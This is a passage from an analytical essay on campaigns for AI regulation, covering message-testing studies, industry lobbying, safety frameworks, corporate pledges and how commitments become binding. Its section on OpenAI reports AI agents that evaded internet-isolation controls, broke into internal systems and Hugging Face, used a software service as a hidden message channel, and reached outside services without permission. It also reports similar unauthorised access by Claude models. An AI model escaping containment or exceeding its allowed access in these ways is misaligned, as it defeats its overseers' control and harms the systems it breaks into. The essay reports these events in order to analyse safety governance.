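Resignations could remove the people most likely to object to a reckless release. Suppose 30 senior researchers at a laboratory would object, and the managers would back down if 25 did. If ten of the 30 resign in advance, only 20 remain to object and the release goes ahead. Their resignations would help only if the ten could do more outside, by informing the public or helping regulators, than they could have done by staying. One or two well-publicised resignations can plausibly achieve that, but I doubt that the fiftieth would, unless so many people left together that the laboratory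 could not finish its next model.

### Which messages make people act

Polls regularly show that most people worry about AI and want more regulation, yet few get involved. Social Change Lab called this the "mobilization gap" in a funding proposal (described in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*). The group proposed randomly assigning people to read about different AI harms, then measuring what action they would take, such as signing a petition.

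The resulting trial, in March 2026, involved 3,467 British adults. On the researchers' index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening and that affected others they felt responsible for.

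Since the top theme scored 100, the index is presumably relative to the strongest message, so extinction's score of 14 does not mean that it moved 14% of readers. The ranking can also change with the news. The researchers saw anger about child safety rise sharply the week the Grok scandal peaked.

Americans gave similar answers the previous autumn. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 of them sets of four messages drawn from a list of 18 and asked which in each set were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst overall. The method measures relative preference, so a message that ranks last may still persuade people. Each theme also had only three messages, and one about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real" sharply lowered the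 average for mental health. The result for extinction may likewise partly reflect the wording of its messages.

In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but seldom connected the threat of losing them to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain. So although the message about jobs was the most popular in the survey, one about children's safety may be better at getting people to write to a politician.

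Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the threat of extinction fails to mobilise people because they push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and remember what relates to their own lives. Public searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

Other evidence favours talking about extinction, at least to some audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median attendee's estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% at a public talk and discussion at Harvard. Afterwards, 96% of respondents thought the risk should be a global priority. But people who attend such a talk are not typical, as their starting estimate of 50% suggests, and nobody measured whether they did anything later. The British group ControlAI, with a staff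 of three, used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to support AI safety measures. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not make people care less about present harms, which counters a common objection to the extinction argument.

The dispute may be as much about vividness as about scale. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* compared several stories, and the most compelling was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI. It was the only invented story, and it was set in the future. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion. They attribute this to viewers' knowledge of Hiroshima and many viewers' memories of bombed cities. If they are right, people can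 act on a catastrophe they can picture.

The deeper argument against changing a campaign's subject is that recruits bring their own aims. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, an extinction message recruits ten, all of whom want independent testing of frontier models, and a jobs message recruits 50, five of whom do. The jobs campaign is five times larger but has half as many supporters of testing. The writer Anton Leicht fears that a mass movement would adopt misguided proposals, and Transformer quotes a former climate activist, Minh Nguyen, who makes the same complaint about arguments over data centres' water use.

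Local opposition to data centres shows that many people are willing to act. A small-town petition against one in Pennsylvania gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project, whereas about 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest. Signing is easier than marching, so these figures exaggerate the difference in support. A developer that loses one site can also train the same model at another. A campaign that begins with water or jobs eventually needs to ask for something that changes the model, such as testing before release, and its supporters may not back that demand.

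### The industry's money

Developers and their investors campaign too, with far more money. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president whose other donations set off QuitGPT. According to Transformer, the network aims to support candidates who back a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who don't.

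Such spending also weakens campaigns aimed at companies by making a law less likely. In the earlier example of the concession rule, activists had to threaten a loss of only $8 million because the company saw a 50% chance of a law. If political spending cuts that chance to 10%, activists have to threaten a loss of $17.6 million.

Supporters of AI regulation have begun to spend as well. The Future of Life Institute announced a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for regulation in February 2026, and Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes Leading the Future. A group that depends on one developer's money will find it harder to criticise that developer.

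Despite the industry's money, its allies failed twice in 2025 to have Congress override state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one attempt. Later that year, supporters tried to put a similar clause into the annual defence bill. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* cites a poll in which 57% of voters opposed this and 19% supported it, and more than 200 lawmakers objected. Congress left the clause out. In December, however, President Trump signed an executive order, which needed no vote, setting up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

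The Senate vote suggests that AI regulation had not yet become a party issue, and most campaigners want to keep it that way. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, says that climate change became polarised in America and that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs". Ehret's experiment shows why, since players turned down money to keep a choice that signalled loyalty to a party.

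Campaigners have had some success in winning support across the political spectrum. The superintelligence statement has prominent supporters on the left and the right, and people from across British politics signed the letter to Google. Trippenbach and colleagues found that voters in both parties see children's safety as their issue, and that Trump voters responded to messages about weapons of mass destruction. QuitGPT, by contrast, made a partisan demand about Republican donations.

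Careful wording may not be enough, though, because campaigners don't control which candidates the industry funds. If Leading the Future's money went mostly to one party, that party's politicians would have a reason to oppose regulation, and many of the party's voters would adopt those politicians' views on AI.

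## Whether developers copy one another and keep their promises

One developer's concession becomes an industry rule only if its rivals adopt it and they all keep it after public attention fades. Developers publish and date many of their rules, so outsiders can see who adopted a rule first, how quickly others followed, and what the companies later deleted.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy was based on if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would add stricter protections against its misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place.

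Anthropic hoped other companies would copy the policy, and it later claimed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI did publish its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. But OpenAI (2025) also lists promises it made to governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on it. Google DeepMind did not publish its framework until May 2024, just before a summit in Seoul where governments were asking developers for this kind of document.

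Sixteen companies promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. The companies agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

| Date | Companies with a framework | Event |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 | Anthropic publishes |
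| December 2023 | 2 | OpenAI publishes |
| May 2024 | 3 | Google DeepMind publishes; Seoul summit |
| March 2025 | 12 | Paris summit the month before |
| December 2025 | 12 of the 20 that signed | Six have published nothing |

METR (2025) names twelve companies that adopted frameworks, three in the first eight months and nine in the next ten, so adoption sped up as more companies joined. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, and xAI's was still a draft. A shared deadline explains this timing better than imitation, which would have given them little reason to choose the same month. Anthropic's framework was the model, and governments persuaded most of the other companies to write their own.

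The spread of frameworks then stalled. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without one in December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. A norm cascade should have led these companies to publish frameworks, especially as they had already promised to. Three of the six are Chinese, but Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates did publish, so being based outside the United States is at most part of the explanation. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024 and may have had no frontier model for a framework to cover.

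A few specialists did much of the persuading behind the first frameworks, which no crowd of users or protesters had demanded. These specialists included METR, then called ARC Evals, which had advised Anthropic on its policy. They resemble Finnemore and Sikkink's norm entrepreneurs. Their request was also easy to meet, since publishing a document is the kind of policy that, in the six-company game, each company adopts more readily once others have.

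### Whether companies do what they publish

The best evidence on this concerns the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made to President Biden's administration. Seven companies made them in July 2023 and eight more did so in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in 2024.

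*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' parameters from theft, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because it might guard its parameters well without saying so, but nobody outside the company could tell that it had kept the promise.

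Some of the commitments were also too vague to check, and Wang recommends that future ones be more specific. A promise to "invest in security", for example, is almost impossible to break. An if-then promise is easier to check, provided people can agree on when the "if" has happened.

### Documents on how models should behave

Model-behaviour documents have spread much more slowly. In May 2023, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a list of principles it was already using in training, some of them drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. OpenAI published its Model Spec a year later. Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026, 28 months after OpenAI. The gap between adopters grew, and three companies in more than three years is too few to call a cascade.

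Few companies published these documents, perhaps because governments had set no deadline for doing so. The documents are also harder to write than a safety framework because they have to cover ordinary conversations as well as disasters. Once they are published, critics can quote them against the company. When GPT-4o began flattering its users in April 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec already instructed models not to be sycophantic, so users could complain that the company was breaking its own rule.

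Microsoft seems to have learned from its rivals. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described the company's draft code of conduct for AI models as a constitution of sorts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft is 37 pages long, and Microsoft intends it to guide models from 2027 onwards, Revell reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). THE Journal reported the same month that the draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

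Microsoft published the draft code two days after the heads of the largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development. The draft is 37 pages, too long to have been written in two days, so the endorsements can't have prompted it, though they may have affected when it came out. The rule against working around restrictions could be a response to what OpenAI's agents did in July, which was public by then. Microsoft has not yet trained a model on the code, and it opened the text to public consultation, so the final version could be weaker or stronger.

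### Google's weapons pledge

The promise that staff won from Google in 2018 is the longest test so far of whether a concession lasts. Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In a letter reported by The New York Times that April, more than 3,000 employees argued that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract.

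Google also published a set of AI principles, with a passage titled "AI applications we will not pursue". *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that the list included weapons and other technologies likely to cause overall harm. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement from the privacy group EPIC, adds that Google ruled out certain surveillance systems and technologies that undermine human rights.

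In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that Google had dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles it had pledged to follow. Another reason was that Google lacked some of the required security certifications.

No large rival followed Google. The pledge set it apart from Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that October that the company would keep supplying the military. A year later Microsoft won the cloud contract that Google had passed up, though the Pentagon eventually cancelled it.

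The companies eventually converged on looser rules. In January 2024 OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies, as The Intercept reported. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the passage on applications it would not pursue. AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the deletion came weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration.

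In a blog post, senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited "global competition" for leadership in AI and an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" as the company's reasons for dropping the pledge, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). Google DeepMind announced an update to its safety framework the same day. A company can evidently tighten one promise while it drops another, so its reputation for caution doesn't reliably predict whether it will keep a particular promise.

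That summer Google signed one of the Pentagon's four prototype contracts for AI tools, and it later agreed to supply the military's classified networks. Its staff no longer had the influence they had in 2018. In April 2024 Google had dismissed about 50 employees, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

The weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months, far longer than the news coverage of the protest. Google probably kept it that long because breaking it would have been embarrassing and keeping it was tolerable while the military bought little AI. By 2025 the military market for AI was larger, rivals had already relaxed their own rules, and the new administration wanted companies to cooperate. One company can keep a promise for years without it becoming a norm, but the promise is then vulnerable whenever the company has more to lose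 by keeping it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Unlike the old promise, the new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list of protections it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

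Anthropic's own review gives three reasons in more detail. Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish.

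Political priorities had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth, so governments were unlikely to make rivals take the same precautions. And one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections on its own. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that defending a model's parameters against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

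A promise about a distant danger has a low expected cost, which rises as the danger approaches. Suppose a company in 2023 sees a 2% chance that its promise will require it to pause in the coming year, at a cost of $500 million. The promise has an expected cost of $10 million. If by 2026 the chance is 20%, and a pause would cost $5 billion because the business has grown, the expected cost is $1 billion. The company is therefore more tempted to withdraw the promise as the public's need for it grows.

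Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarised their reaction by asking why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that the original promise had been unconditional. If Anthropic had meant to bind itself only if its rivals did too, he wrote, it could have written that into the policy.

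A conditional promise would have been more honest, and perhaps more useful. A rival has no reason to match a company that will pause regardless, but it might match one that pauses only if others do. Anthropic presents its new recommendations as advice to the industry, not as something it will do once its rivals agree, so they fall short of a conditional promise.

Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and open the reasoning to outside reviewers in certain circumstances, although its models in February did not yet require such a review. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Outsiders therefore get more information about the risks but less assurance that Anthropic will stop because of them.

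Withdrawing the promise seems to have done little harm to Anthropic's public standing. Four days later, after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, Claude topped Apple's U.S. App Store. The people who downloaded it were rewarding Anthropic for keeping a different promise, and most of them had probably never heard of the scaling policy.

Frequent revisions make it even harder for the public to keep track. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, four from the 29 months before version 3.0 and five from between February and July 2026. Many of the changes may be minor, but an outsider has to compare the texts to find out.

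### What OpenAI changed after its agents broke out

Accidents have changed OpenAI's behavior more than any letter or boycott. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into part of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they used a service for installing software as a message board. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's later rules, describes these events.

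On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Eleven days later it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also began monitoring far more of its models' activity. It estimated that this would use about 20% as much computing power as the models themselves.

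On September 20, an agent working on a training task that involved searching found a gap in the system that translates web addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. That rule covered likely breaches of critical security boundaries, and it is unclear whether this alert counted as one.

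OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. On 28 September it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent, and the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Employees appear to have directly influenced the decision in this case, but their role in the pauses is less certain. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals at a staff meeting after warnings from former researchers and several resignations. But the August pause came before the prominent resignations of September, so those resignations can't have caused it. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September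 and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing some training may therefore have been less of a sacrifice than usual, although OpenAI gave safety as its reason.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a seventh of the six months requested in the 2023 pause letter, and covered only part of one company's work. But the letter had produced no pause. OpenAI accepted the new security measures despite the "great cost and delays" it said they brought to its research, because a model that breaks out of a test endangers the company that built it. Chemical plants and nuclear utilities likewise made the most progress in preventing accidents that hurt their own owners.

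OpenAI's rivals did not copy the pause. Instead, all the leading companies signed a letter about "pacing" the technology. Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by the end of September it had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had reported an incident of its own, as Mascellino noted. Neither company is known to have paused training in response.

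The pauses ended, but OpenAI turned some of what it had learned into written rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out three stages for a model, with a safety review before each move to the next. During research, OpenAI keeps frontier models off the internet and has its strongest models attack the barriers to test them. During staff use, a model can read the company's internal messages and source code, and OpenAI relies more on monitoring and the model's own good behaviour. Before public release, OpenAI adds more tests, including some by outsiders for its most capable models.

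Staff can now order a central system to halt a research job, and the model's output stops within 35 seconds. This works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs, and output also stops if the central system fails. That is a large improvement on two and a half hours, though the 35 seconds don't include the time before somebody gives the order.

These rules are more specific than anything a campaign has obtained, but OpenAI wrote them, enforces them and can change them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that the outside evaluators Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic had promised outside evaluators similar access on 12 September, so this may be the clearest case of one developer copying another's burdensome practice. The White House accord,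 signed between those two dates, also called for outside auditors, and OpenAI may have been responding to that.

### How a promise becomes binding

Google withdrew its pledge by editing a web page. A promise becomes binding when withdrawing or breaking it has consequences that the company can't avoid by publishing a sympathetic blog post. Governments have attached such consequences to developers' promises in different ways.

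| | What it fixes | Penalty for breaking it | How a company can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Up to $1 million per violation | Rewrite the framework and publish the reasons |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue | Leave the code, but still obey the Act |
| White House accord | Safety teams, auditors and board oversight | None | Stop complying |

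California's law, in force since January 2026, holds a company to its current framework. A company can be fined for breaking its commitments, but it can still change the framework to promise less. The law would not have prevented Google or Anthropic from abandoning their promises. Google's pledge was about weapons contracts, which the law does not cover, and Anthropic revised its policy openly and explained why.

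Developers have also begun to keep separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary commitments. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California and European Union requirements. When it published that document, it explained that its older Preparedness Framework, which it still keeps, includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework too. If regulators treat only the legal document as a company's official framework, the more ambitious promises stay voluntary, and the company could weaken them without changing anything a regulator enforces.

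The European rules have larger penalties. The AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it as evidence that it is obeying the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and still has to comply with the Act in some other way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission has to prove a breach first, which may be difficult because the Act requires adequate precautions and experts disagree about what is adequate.

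The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no penalties, but President Trump called it morally binding. Mascellino describes its four layers, under which a company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent auditor who checks again, and a committee of independent board members to whom all of them report.

The accord does go further than California's SB 53 in one respect, because SB 53 lets developers decide when to bring in outsiders. The six companies also agreed to deadlines in December, after meeting the administration's AI task force. Each agreed to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January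 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same date.

A deadline makes it easier to embarrass companies into keeping a voluntary promise, and the Paris summit served as one for safety frameworks. On 1 January, journalists can ask the six companies that signed who their auditors are, and a company with no answer will stand out. Microsoft and Amazon also train models but did not sign, so nobody can hold them to the timetable.

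The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, might also be able to enforce the accord. It has long treated a broken privacy policy as a form of deception, and it could in principle treat a broken safety promise the same way. It would need to show that the promise misled customers, and the government that negotiated the accord would have to want to bring the case.

The auditors may matter less than the December deadline for hiring them suggests. The accord calls on them to assess whether the controls work, which is harder than checking whether a company has written procedures. But Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract and leave the audit for later.
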